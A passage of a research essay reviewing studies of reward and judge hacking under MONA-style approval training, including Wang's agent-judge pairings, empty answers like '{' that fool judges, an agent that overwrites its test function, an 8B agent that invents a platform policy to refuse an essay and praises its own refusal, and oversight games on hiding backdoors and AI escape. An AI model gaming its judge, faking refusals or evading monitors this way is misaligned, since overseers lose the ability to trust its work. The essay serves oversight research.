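The agent with a horizon of 1 gets the best result by luck. Ruling out such cases requires assumptions about which tasks an agent will face, and Lindner said the team had found no set of assumptions they were happy with. They therefore offer no general theorem about how the horizon affects safety or performance.

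Lindner was surprised at how little the noise mattered, but he called random noise "a pretty benign noise model". Dangerous hacks tend to be subtle, so random errors will seldom reward every step needed to set one up. Filan objected that people make systematic mistakes, and that a realistic judge would too. Lindner agreed that systematic bias could be worse than random noise. He doubted that it would often reward the first steps of a multi-step hack, but considered the question open.

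The noise tests are even less informative about an agent that wins approval for useless actions, because that problem comes mainly from persistent mistakes. In a small grid with random errors, mistakes about different positions are unrelated. Lindner suggested chatbots as a source of evidence on systematic bias, because developers usually train them on ratings of single replies, which is already close to MONA.

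### Heath's learned judge

In his own experiments, Heath replaced the perfect approval in the camera task with a learned judge. He trained two simple classifiers on example moves from recorded episodes. One estimated the probability that a move belonged to intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval score was the first probability minus the second.

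None of the agents trained on such scores returned to heavy hacking. The best run, mentioned earlier, used 512 examples and a horizon of 1. It produced no hacking but only 11.9% intended behaviour.

This result is more likely due to far too little training than to a judge that approved of useless moves. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, whereas the original agents had about a million. If every episode ran to the limit of 50 moves, 1,536 steps would cover only about 30 episodes. Each move subtracts 0.01 from the score, so an agent that wanders until its time runs out scores −0.5. This one averaged −0.363, so it seems to have spent most episodes wandering.

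That also explains why there was no hacking. An agent that rarely gets one box into the hole will hardly ever get two in, however its judge scores blocking the camera. Heath makes the same point and adds that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach the agent anything. Most of his results come from single runs, so chance could also have affected them.

Training an agent with perfect approval for the same 1,536 steps would help separate these explanations. If that agent also failed, the short training would be enough to explain the result. Training for longer with the learned judge would also help. The agent should show the intended behaviour more often if it was merely undertrained, but if the judge makes exploitable mistakes, its scores might keep rising while the agent still fails.

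Even a successful long run would have differed from real oversight in an important way, because Heath's judge learned from episodes already labelled "intended" or "hacked". MONA is meant for situations where the overseer may be unable to recognise a hack, and such an overseer couldn't supply those labels.

### Tests on more realistic agents

The MONA team began with more ambitious versions of the coding task and with tasks for several agents. Lindner told Filan that they had hoped for very realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them. The agents of the time didn't try reasonable strategies often enough for training to improve them. By mid-2025 he thought such demonstrations would be much easier to produce, because developers had become better at reinforcement learning and the models were more capable to begin with.

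Work published since then has come closer to realistic agents, though none of it tests MONA. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) turned a set of classic gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures what the designers wanted. In one of them, a boat is supposed to complete laps of a track and earns points at certain squares. GPT-5-mini found that it could earn points by repeatedly stepping onto one of these squares and back off. It kept going after writing in its reasoning that it was moving back and forth. Its hidden score was 12.7, compared with 48.4 for a Qwen model that completed laps.

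GPT-5-mini received no training on this game, so the loop came from habits it already had. MONA wouldn't necessarily prevent such a loop, because it controls only what further training rewards. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the gap between visible reward and hidden score widened. Assigning credit to individual actions more precisely didn't solve the problem. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy early and settled on it before discovering the intended one. But the reward came from fixed rules, so these experiments provide little evidence about how an agent would exploit a judge's opinion.

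A more practical system, described in *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), does use a judge. It trains agents on long tasks, such as working in a computer terminal, and rewards each step with

o + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m) / m

where o is the outcome reward for the whole task and the r's are m separate ratings of that step by a language model. The judge sees what happened immediately after the action, as Shah recommended for the restaurant booking. Averaging several ratings removes some random errors but leaves any mistake that the judge makes every time. The experiments found that the ratings helped on long tasks. Since every step also receives the outcome reward, however, they can't show how an agent would behave with approval alone. The outcome could correct an agent that had started to collect good ratings for useless steps, and it could equally teach the agent a multi-step hack.

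The closest match to the original worry, that agents will take actions that look diligent but accomplish nothing, appears in *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), which describes a training method for agents that use software tools. Part of the reward comes from a language model that checks whether the agent followed a good working pattern, such as fixing an error and trying again several times. An agent can satisfy this check by running the same test command repeatedly without fixing anything. The developers expected agents to learn this kind of behavior, so they added automatic penalties for repeated and empty commands. Because the check rewards patterns across several steps, the paper doesn't show how often the same thing would happen under MONA.

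None of these experiments, including those in the MONA paper, trains a capable agent for a long time against a fallible judge of single steps. Such a test would need a judge with a consistent blind spot that the agent could plausibly discover, a long training run using only the judge's scores, and a reliable measure of success that is not used in training. Researchers could then repeat it with stronger agents and the same judge. Lindner recommended starting with a task where someone actually wants to build the best possible agent, then working out how to supply the approval. He thought approval would be hard to study well in a task invented for that purpose.

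## Why judge hacking might stop, or start, at some level of capability

Until someone runs such a test, predictions about stronger agents rest mostly on argument. Daniel wondered whether judge hacking might stop "above a certain level of basic capability". In the discussion under the post by Farquhar and colleagues, this idea is easy to confuse with similar-sounding ones that lead to different predictions.

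### Four claims about capability

Shah saw no reason to expect a weak agent to hack a competent judge, which implies that the risk is low until the agent becomes more capable.

Daniel's own suggestion is nearly the reverse. He gave no reason for it, but the natural one is that an agent that can't book tables can win approval only by looking busy. Once it can book them reliably, booking a table becomes the easiest way to look useful. If so, the risk would be highest for weak agents and would disappear as they improved.

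Biddulph cautioned that a human rater might be unable to follow an agent that is intelligent enough or reasons for long enough.

On one reading of Christiano's approval-directed agents, an agent's level of capability doesn't affect its safety as long as its overseer is slightly more capable. The overseer can notice and correct each mistake as it happens, so she doesn't need to foresee everything. A novice supervised by a competent amateur would be as safe as an expert supervised by a slightly better expert.

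| Claim | Risk as the agent's capability rises |
|---|---|
| A weak agent can't hack a competent judge (Shah) | Near zero, then rising from some level |
| Real progress becomes the easiest way to win approval (Daniel) | High, then falling to near zero |
| The judge eventually can't follow the agent (Biddulph) | Low up to about human level, then rising |
| Only the agent's distance from the judge matters (a reading of Christiano) | Low while the judge stays ahead, rising once the agent overtakes her |

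Shah and Biddulph could both be right, since they describe opposite ends of much the same curve of risk against capability. Shah and Daniel disagree about weak agents, partly because Shah seems to use "hack" to mean exploiting the judge, while Daniel was worried about any action that looks good and achieves nothing.

### Can a weak agent hack its judge?

The hovering claw and the small model that satisfied the Qwen judge with one empty sentence were both weak agents. Shah could fairly answer that neither judge was competent, because no attentive person would give full marks to an opening sentence. But his claim would then be much narrower, covering only judges whose mistakes stay hidden even after a long search.

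Understanding the grader seems to matter for frequent hacking. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write programs and rewarded it for passing a set of tests with three known loopholes. At intervals they questioned it about a fixed set of solutions. The model showed signs of being able to tell whether a solution was correct after about 27 rounds of training, whether the tests would accept it after 47, and how it got past them after 103. Hacks didn't reach a quarter of the model's answers until about round 164.

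In one of their examples, the model used a hack before understanding it. Asked to sort a list, it returned an object programmed to count as equal to anything. In its reasoning at round 40, the model treated this as a correct solution. By round 140, it acknowledged that the object sorted nothing but would still pass the tests. This fits a version of Shah's claim in which weak agents find hacks by accident but rarely rely on them. However, the grader was an automatic test suite, and a person's opinion might be easier or harder to exploit.

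### When honest work wins more approval

A small model shows what Daniel's suggestion requires. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes, 30% of honest attempts that fail, and 60% of actions that are empty but polished. If an honest attempt succeeds with probability s, its chance of approval is

0.9s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.6s

This exceeds 0.6 when s exceeds 0.5, so doing the work wins more approval than the empty action only when the agent succeeds more than half the time. This is the kind of threshold Daniel had in mind.

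The calculation assumes that the agent gets better at the task without getting better at faking it. That is hard to believe of a language model, because the fluency and knowledge that improve real work also improve imitations of it. The table compares three agents. When an agent has no honest skill, the judge accepts 60% of its empty actions. As the agent's success rate rises to 100%, this acceptance rate stays at 60% for one agent, rises steadily to 80% for another, and rises steadily to 95% for the third.

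| Honest attempts that succeed | Honest work approved | Empty action approved, no better at faking | Empty action approved, rising to 80% | Empty action approved, rising to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 40% | 54% | 60% | 68% | 74% |
| 60% | 66% | 60% | 72% | 81% |
| 80% | 78% | 60% | 76% | 88% |
| 100% | 90% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

If acceptance of the empty action rises to 80%, the threshold moves from a success rate of 50% to 75%. If it rises to 95%, there is no threshold, because even an agent that never fails gets more approval for doing nothing. The judge rejects a tenth of that agent's real successes but only a twentieth of its empty actions.

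Whether Daniel's suggestion holds depends on which skill grows faster, and by how much. In the last column, approval of the empty action rises by 28 points from the top row to the bottom, and approval of honest work by 48. Approval of honest work still never catches up, because it starts too far behind and can't go above 90%.

The appended problems that fooled Rahman and colleagues' judge are an example of this. They earned full marks, so greater mathematical skill could not have earned more.

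### Why an agent might never reach the threshold

Even where a threshold exists, training can hold an agent below it. Suppose an agent succeeds at its task 40% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of its empty actions. The judge approves only 54% of its honest work, so training favours the empty action and the agent practises the real task less and less. If the agent starts with a 60% success rate, training favours honest work instead. The outcome therefore depends on how capable the agent is when approval training begins, and a developer might do better to teach it the task by other means first.

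The success rate also depends on the task, and developers give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. An agent could be far above the threshold for booking restaurants but far below it for designing aeroplanes. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in coding agents. Stronger models gamed their tests less, but models gamed them more when the programs were larger.

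Penalties also shift the threshold. For example, if a length penalty deducts 0.1 from an honest attempt because it is longer than an empty one, training favors the honest attempt only when s is above two thirds.

Economists and computer scientists have studied the same choice in people, such as students who can either learn a subject or learn to pass the exam. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) works out when an evaluator can design a scoring rule that leads people to improve rather than merely game it. In the model in *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), the overall pattern of behaviour depends on the relative effort and effectiveness of gaming and improving. Moving the pass mark changes who games the test but not this pattern, which suggests that an overseer may not be able to stop empty actions just by raising her standards.

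*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) states a limit that no scoring rule can get past. If improving costs c⁺ per unit and gaming costs c⁻, a person who faces a single assessment never chooses to improve when c⁺ is greater than c⁻. Someone who faces repeated assessments has more reason to improve, because the improvement lasts. The condition for never improving becomes

(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

where β and γ are numbers below 1 that reflect how much of the improvement lasts and how far ahead the person looks. If improving costs 2, gaming costs 1.5 and βγ is 0.5, the effective cost of improving falls to 1, and a suitable rule can make it worthwhile.

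A MONA agent resembles the person who faces a single assessment, because training rewards each action only according to its own score. Groundwork for later actions earns no extra reward unless the overseer recognises its value and includes it in her approval. The analogy is loose, because training doesn't penalise effort unless the developer adds a penalty for it. But it suggests that the short-sightedness that prevents multi-step hacks could also remove one reason to do real work.

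### Working and faking together

So far the agent has had to choose between honest work and an empty action. A more capable agent could attempt the task and fake the result only when the attempt fails. If the judge accepts 60% of these disguised failures, the agent's approval is

0.9s + 0.6(1 − s) = 0.6 + 0.3s

Attempting the task and disguising any failure beats honest work at every success rate below 100%, and it beats the empty action at every rate above zero. A more capable agent has fewer failures to disguise, but no reason to stop disguising them. Approved fakes make up 30% of its attempts at a 50% success rate and 6% at a 90% success rate. The strategy requires the agent to know when it has failed, which was the first ability to appear in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues.

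Only part of Daniel's idea holds up, and a bound in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) captures that part. The judge can't approve more than 100% of answers, so her approval rate can exceed the agent's true accuracy by at most the agent's error rate. An agent that is right 90% of the time can be overrated by at most 10 percentage points.

However, the bound depends on the agent's actual accuracy, which can be lower than its ability allows. An agent that can do the task but submits only empty actions has zero accuracy, so the bound allows any amount of overrating. Even a small gap can cause significant harm, because the remaining 10% may include the hardest and most important tasks.

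### When the judge can no longer follow

In the model, the risk can return after training has come to favour honest work. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time gets 78% approval for honest work, well above the 60% it gets for empty actions. If it later becomes good enough at faking for the judge to accept 79% of its empty actions, training will start to favour those.

The risk can also return even if the agent gets no better at faking. Suppose the agent's best work becomes so unusual that the judge recognises only 55% of its real successes. An agent that always succeeds then gets 55% approval for honest work and 60% for doing nothing. An overseer who turns down good work that she doesn't understand, such as a Move 37, therefore loses that work and also makes empty work more attractive by comparison.

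Biddulph proposed marking down leaps that the human can't follow. This needn't push the agent towards empty actions if it can reach the same result through smaller steps that the human understands, but it might if no such steps exist. Biddulph expected a human in the loop to keep the agent from learning actions that are obviously bad to people, such as writing gibberish. If so, any bad actions the agent did learn would be ones that look sound to people.

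An agent that has stopped hacking may also be quick to start again. Beigi and colleagues trained a model on flawed tests until about 40% of its answers were hacks, then switched to a complete set of tests, and hacks fell to 3%. After 80 rounds they brought back the flawed tests, and frequent hacking returned within 22 rounds, compared with 164 the first time. The model could explain the loopholes throughout. If an agent learned to hack while it was weak, passing Daniel's threshold might only suppress the habit until its judge fell behind.

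### Is a judge who is slightly ahead enough?

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, contrasts a "gap account", in which hacking depends on the capability gap between agent and judge, with a "judge account", in which the judge's own quality matters most. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, take the gap account and describe the problem as worst when the judge is weaker than the agent. Their agent started out slightly worse than its judge at mathematics and soon overtook it, so the gap can change within one training run.

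The main objection is that an agent can know things about its own action that a more capable judge doesn't. An example on Arbital uses a Sudoku-like puzzle with many valid solutions. The agent has to fill in some of the squares so that the puzzle can still be completed. The judge is better at such puzzles, but the solutions she finds mostly don't match the agent's squares, so she can't tell whether those squares can be part of a complete solution.

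In another example from the same entry, the agent has to produce a picture of a cat with no hidden message. The judge can't tell which pictures hide a message, so she has to score them all alike, and the agent has no incentive to leave the message out.

A comment under the entry points out that the agent can prove its Sudoku squares are right by showing the full solution, and the judge can reward it for doing so, but no short proof shows that a picture contains nothing hidden. Everyday tasks involve both kinds of claim. A booking agent can show the confirmation page, but it can't easily show that it did nothing else with the user's card details.

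A judge who is far more capable than the agent has a different drawback. If she is better at everything, the agent may do no more than copy her, which is safe and may be cheaper than having her do the work, but adds no new ability. A reader of the MONA post listed copying as one of three habits an agent might settle into. The others were choosing actions that are impressive but useless, and finding useful actions that the overseer wouldn't have thought of. One of the paper's authors replied that performance on reliable measures had risen during MONA training, which looked like the last of these habits, and that some of the feedback had come from sources other than an AI judge, such as whether the code passed its tests.

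The third habit can develop only if the agent is better than the judge at finding good actions while the judge is still better at recognising bad ones. General capability is a poor measure of either skill, so knowing that a judge is "slightly ahead" of an agent overall doesn't help much in predicting whether the agent can fool her.

### Where the agents of late 2026 stand

Biddulph assumed in early 2025 that a human helped by AI debaters would not be too easy to fool. This assumption was meant for agents that were not yet superhuman and reasoned for less than a million tokens. By late 2026, models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical results that had been open for decades. The assumption therefore no longer covers everything the best agents do.

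The limit on length is the easier of the two conditions to check. One task in Zhao and colleagues' benchmark is to write an operating system kernel, and the reference version has about 110,000 lines. At roughly ten tokens a line, the code comes to 1.1 million tokens, before any reasoning. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second would pass a million in about five and a half hours. Many tasks that take a person a day take an agent much less time than that, so a lot of useful work still fits under the limit, including any restaurant booking. Biddulph offered the million-token figure as a judgement, without a calculation, so problems need not begin at exactly that point.

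Whether agents are "superhuman" depends on the task. The mathematical results show that models can produce work that few people could have produced and many human judges would struggle to follow. But a computer can check a formal proof from beginning to end, so developers don't need an overseer's opinion of each step, and it does no harm if she can't follow the proof. Long software projects are harder to check, because tests cover only part of what users want and, as Zhao and colleagues point out, agents now write more code than any developer can review.

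Shah's reassurance also applies in far fewer cases than it once did, because it was about an agent weaker than a person. It still applies to small, cheap agents doing simple tasks under careful supervision. For the strongest agents, any reason to expect little judge hacking has to come from Daniel's argument or the quality of the judge.

The MONA paper advised against using the method on 2025 systems for a different reason. Farquhar and colleagues thought developers could probably still detect and patch reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They expected this to stop being true as capabilities grew, especially once models looked able to copy themselves. They thought a developer might need MONA sooner if even rare, disguised failures of a safety property would be unacceptable.

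They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply. Their warning is about ordinary reinforcement learning, but it applies equally to MONA's judge when the hack fits within a single action. If the judge catches nine out of ten kinds of empty action, training will remove those nine and reinforce the tenth.

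## Measurements of judge hacking with stronger judges and stronger agents

In most experiments on how judge hacking changes with capability, a judge scores whole answers. Under MONA, a whole answer is a single large step, so these experiments can't show what happens when an overseer scores hundreds of small steps.

### Twelve pairings of agent and judge

Wang ran the most direct test of whether hacking depends on the judge's lead over the agent or on the judge's own quality. The two are hard to separate because a better judge also has a bigger lead. Wang therefore used a crossed design, pairing agents of different ability with the same judges, so that some pairings had similar leads but different judges.

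The agents were two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. Before training against a judge, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems, respectively. The smaller agent trained against seven judges and the larger against five, for 12 pairings. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and stayed fixed during training. Each judge saw a problem and a whole solution but not the correct answer, and the agent's reward was the judge's confidence that the solution was right.

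The false positive rate here is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. A judge that starts at 45% has less room to get worse than one that starts at 16%, so Wang rescaled the increase:

fooled fraction = (later rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

A value of 0 means the judge is no worse than it was at the start, and 1 means it accepts every wrong answer. The table covers the seven judges that trained the smaller agent. The second column gives the AUC, which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

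| Judge | AUC | Wrong answers accepted at the start | Wrong answers accepted later | Fooled fraction | Agent's accuracy after 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 0.98 | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1B | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 0.99 | 2% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 0.85 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 0.67 | 30% |
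| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 0.82 | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 0.37 | 33% |

In all 11 pairings where Wang recorded the judges' acceptance rates, the judges accepted more of the agents' answers as training went on. But held-out accuracy, averaged over repeated runs, never rose by more than 4 percentage points, and chance could explain a rise of that size. Under the weaker judges, accuracy fell substantially.

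Wang repeated the training with a reward for the correct final number. The larger agent then gained 5.4 points, so the judges' mistakes seem to have held it back. The smaller agent gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, and it might not have improved much under any reward in so short a run.

The agents could get wrong solutions accepted without strange tricks. In one solution that the 7B judge accepted, every step was correct until the agent added up the 5, 8 and 28 pictures that three children had drawn and got 31 instead of 41. This resembles the strategy from the previous section of attempting the task and disguising any failure, though nothing suggests that the agent knew its sum was wrong.

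Agents fooled better judges less often. Across the 12 pairings, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and its fooled fraction was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The fooled fraction's correlation with the capability gap was weaker, at −0.30, and its interval included zero.

Wang had also chosen two comparisons in advance to test the gap account. In one, the smaller agent faced a 3B judge and the larger agent faced a 7B judge. The 3B judge had the bigger lead over its agent in both size and skill, so the gap account predicted that it would take at least as long to be fooled. Instead, its fooled fraction reached 0.5 after about 26 rounds, while the 7B judge's took about 90. That threshold makes the 7B judge look better, because its fooled fraction levelled off at about 0.4 on average, but the 3B judge still reached a threshold of 0.3 2.6 times sooner. The other comparison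 came out the same way, with 19 rounds against 37.

Twelve pairings with only two agents are too few to settle the question. Wang calculated the gap from the judge's AUC and the agent's accuracy, so for each agent the gap rises and falls exactly with the judge's AUC. The 95% interval for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data don't quite rule out that the correlations are equal. Only one judge was smaller than its agent, and it solved problems about as well as the agent did.

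The models were also tiny by 2026 standards, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first. Within those limits, the results weaken the claim that only the agent's distance from the judge matters. They also count against Shah's claim that a weak agent can't hack a competent judge, unless "competent" excludes a judge with an AUC of 0.89. When both agents faced the same judges, the one that solved 61% of problems fooled them roughly as deeply as the weaker one did, which gives little support to Daniel's suggestion that hacking fades as agents improve.

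Kenton and colleagues found that hacking is worst when the judge is weaker than the agent. This result fits either account, because weakening a judge lowers both its quality and its lead over the agent.

Zhou removed the capability gap between agent and judge by training models on their own verdicts about whole answers. A 4B model's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The original, untrained 8B judge accepted 44% of wrong answers given before training, the lowest rate of three model sizes, and 93% of those given after training, the highest. Unlike the copies that Daniel proposed, these judges had no extra time to think, but matching the agent's capability did not by itself protect them from being gamed.

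### Larger judges and judges that reason

The history of these measurements begins with reward models, which give a whole response one score that predicts how much people would like it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human opinion. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it, and then optimised a language model against the imitations. The true score rose at first and later fell, even though the imitation's score kept rising. When they simply picked the best of many responses, the true score followed

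R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimised responses have moved from the original ones (the square root of the KL divergence). The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the judge's mistakes reduce it. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). With α fixed, halving β doubles both the height of the peak and the distance to it. For reinforcement learning, the best fit replaced βd with β log d.

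Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, and larger reward models led to better true scores. A larger judge can therefore take more optimisation before the true score starts to fall, but in these experiments it still fell eventually. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data, though adding data is another way to improve a judge.

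A larger judge is not always harder to fool when the judges come from different families. *HARVE* (2026) compared eight reward models of 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of whole responses, one good and one written to exploit the scorer. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and the 20B model did worse than several much smaller ones on most types of exploit. In Wang's experiment, the fooled fraction for judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters also varied by family, from 0.37 to 0.85.

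In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether it helps if the judge reasons before rating. They had a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, rate whole responses to everyday requests, and trained smaller judges to predict its ratings. Then they trained agents with 4 to 8 billion parameters against those judges.

Some of the judges gave a score straight away, and every agent trained against one of these hacked it. These agents ended up with high scores from their own judge and low scores from gpt-oss-120b. With larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, the hacking came later and the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher before falling, as Gao and colleagues would have predicted.

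Agents trained against judges that reasoned before scoring got high scores from their own judge and from gpt-oss-120b, but the best of these agents, an 8B Llama model, was gaming its judge. Asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, it claimed that platform policy forbade essays, invented a policy to match, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy consistently across the 100 responses that the team inspected. On a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the agent's creative writing to that of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

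This is strong evidence against relying on a judge's lead over the agent. The agent learned the trick while training with a 4B judge, but it also fooled two much stronger judges that had played no direct part in the training. The result also counts against Daniel's suggestion. An 8B model can surely write 350 words about good habits, so the agent could already do the work honestly, yet the fake still won more approval. This is the case with no threshold in the previous section's model.

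The trick also appeared late in training. Scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 rounds and then climbed quickly, so a team that stopped at round 500 might have concluded that its reasoning judge was safe.

### Why accuracy before training can mislead

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) used judges differently, to check an agent's finished programs for hacks. The 4B agent wrote whole programs and could earn full marks by overwriting the function that tested them. It received a penalty when the judge reported a hack.

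The four judges compared had similar accuracy before training, and the more capable ones tended to lose less of it during training. Agents penalised by the judge GLM 5.1 went on to solve 19.4% of test problems honestly, against 12.7% for agents penalised by Qwen3 235B. Letting the judges reason before judging made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training and GLM 5.1 less accurate. Most runs under Qwen3 235B still ended in hacking, even though it has almost 60 times as many parameters as the weak agent it judged.

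Wong and colleagues also simulated judges by randomly flipping some of the true labels. Simulated judges that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real judges, including those that were more accurate. This fits the earlier argument that persistent mistakes do more harm than random ones.

Which persistent mistakes does an agent find? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a 1.5B agent on mathematics problems against seven judges, again scoring whole answers. They looked at 14 kinds of empty answer that such judges sometimes accept, including a lone "{" and the words "Thought process:". For each kind they calculated

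exposure = how often the agent writes it × how often the judge accepts it

Hacking took hold in 12 of the main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict hacking. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the agent's ordinary answers, yet the agent hacked it in all three runs on hard problems. The agent hacked a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, and the less accurate one on 13%.

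This appears to conflict with Wang's finding that better judges were harder to game, but Wang's judges ranged from poor to fairly good, and their weakness was missing ordinary errors. The judges in the other two studies could mostly spot those errors, so how easily they were gamed depended on rarer mistakes. Accuracy seems to help a judge up to a point, after which its remaining blind spots matter more.

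Lyu and colleagues offer some support for Shah. Their agent almost never tried an empty answer on its own (19 times in 174,760), and it didn't learn to hack in 300 rounds of training, so they had to teach it the tricks first by fine-tuning. A weak agent can fail to exploit a flawed judge because it doesn't find the flaw.

Wang's equally small agents needed no planted trick, because they exploited the judge's acceptance of ordinary wrong answers. About 77% of the smaller agent's early practice answers were wrong, and the 7B judge accepted about 16% of wrong answers. That makes roughly eight accepted mistakes in a batch of 64 answers, from the first round onwards. In the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, no trick took hold with an exposure below about two in a batch of 256. So whether a weak agent hacks its judge depends on whether it already produces the kind of bad answer that the judge accepts.

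### Less hacking on problems the agent can solve

The best evidence for Daniel's suggestion comes from changing the problems instead of the agent. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of training runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the agent, which initially solved about 17% of the hard ones and about 76% of the easy ones. Hacking took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none.

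Part of the reason is the training method, which compares eight answers to the same problem. If the judge accepts a share q of them, each accepted answer gets a boost of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems, which gives a boost of about 1.9, and about 65% on easy problems, which gives a boost of about 0.7. A trick that gets past the judge therefore receives a much larger boost when honest answers rarely succeed.

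Wong and colleagues saw the same tendency in their programming task. Without a judge, the agent learned to hack in every run when it could initially solve about 20% of the problems, but in only 60% of runs when it could initially solve about 49%. Doubling the length of the runs with easier problems made little difference, so the easier problems didn't merely delay the hacking.

Their reward figures allow a calculation like the one in the previous section. Code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a report from the judge subtracts 3. Suppose the judge is right 90% of the time and its errors are random. A hack then earns 3.5 − 2.7 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − 0.3, where s is the success rate, so honest work earns more once s exceeds 20%. With a judge that is right 70% of the time, the threshold rises to 60%.

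These are thresholds of the kind Daniel had in mind, but they hold only if the judge's errors stay random. Once the agent learns a pattern in those errors, the average reward for a hack rises, and so does the threshold. The refusals in the study by Liu and colleagues show what can happen when an agent learns such a pattern.

### A model of oversight by capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, model oversight as a game between a Guard and a Houdini, who tries to get past the Guard. Each player has an Elo rating for the game, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

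1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two ratings. A player's rating depends on its general capability. It stays at a floor until the player is capable enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

In this model, the capability gap between judge and agent alone determines the win rate only if both lines have the same slope, though people often cite the model without that condition. Suppose the Guard gains 1 rating point for each point of general capability and the Houdini gains half a point. If both become 200 points more capable, the capability gap stays the same, but the Guard's rating rises by 200 and the Houdini's by 100. If they were evenly matched before, the Guard now wins 64% of the time.

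The slopes differed in the four games that Engels and colleagues tried. In debates, where the Guard judges which side is right, more capable Guards did better, but more capable Houdinis did hardly any better. In a game about hiding a backdoor in a program, capability helped the Houdinis more than the Guards. So these measurements also weaken the claim that only the capability gap between Guard and Houdini matters.

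The backdoor game also gives evidence on whether skill at faking grows with general ability. The more capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but their working backdoors were no more likely to escape the Guard's notice. If that held widely, it would support Daniel's suggestion, but these backdoors were simple and often obvious to people.

Engels and colleagues support Biddulph's expectation that oversight gets harder as the agent becomes more capable than its overseer. They calculated how often oversight would succeed if the overseen model were 400 points more capable than the trusted model (the Guard), allowing for a chain of intermediate models, each overseeing the next. The success rate was about 52% for debate, 14% for the party game Mafia, 10% for backdoors and 9% for a war game about an AI trying to escape. The players only followed prompts and weren't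 rewarded in training for beating the Guard. The outcome of the whole game decided the winner, so the Guard wasn't scoring individual steps.

### Stronger agents against the same reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found early evidence that hacking can start suddenly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, they trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed reward formulas in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, diabetes treatment and a video game. More capable agents did worse on the true objective in five of the nine cases, and the drop was abrupt in four of those five.

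One formula rewarded high average speed on a motorway, although the real goal was short journeys. Small networks let a car merge from the slip road, which slowed the others slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, so traffic on the main road sped up while the stopped car stayed on the slip road.

This pattern fits Shah's claim, which implies little hacking until the agent is strong enough to find the exploit. But the reward was a fixed formula applied throughout each simulation, so no judge evaluated single actions or finished work.

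Later results have been less clear. Gao and colleagues optimised language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. They had expected the larger model to exploit the reward model faster, but both models' true scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting point, and the gap between the reward model's score and the true score was also nearly the same. Wang's two agents also showed no consistent effect of size. Neither comparison covers a wide enough range of ability to rule out a sudden change in more capable models.

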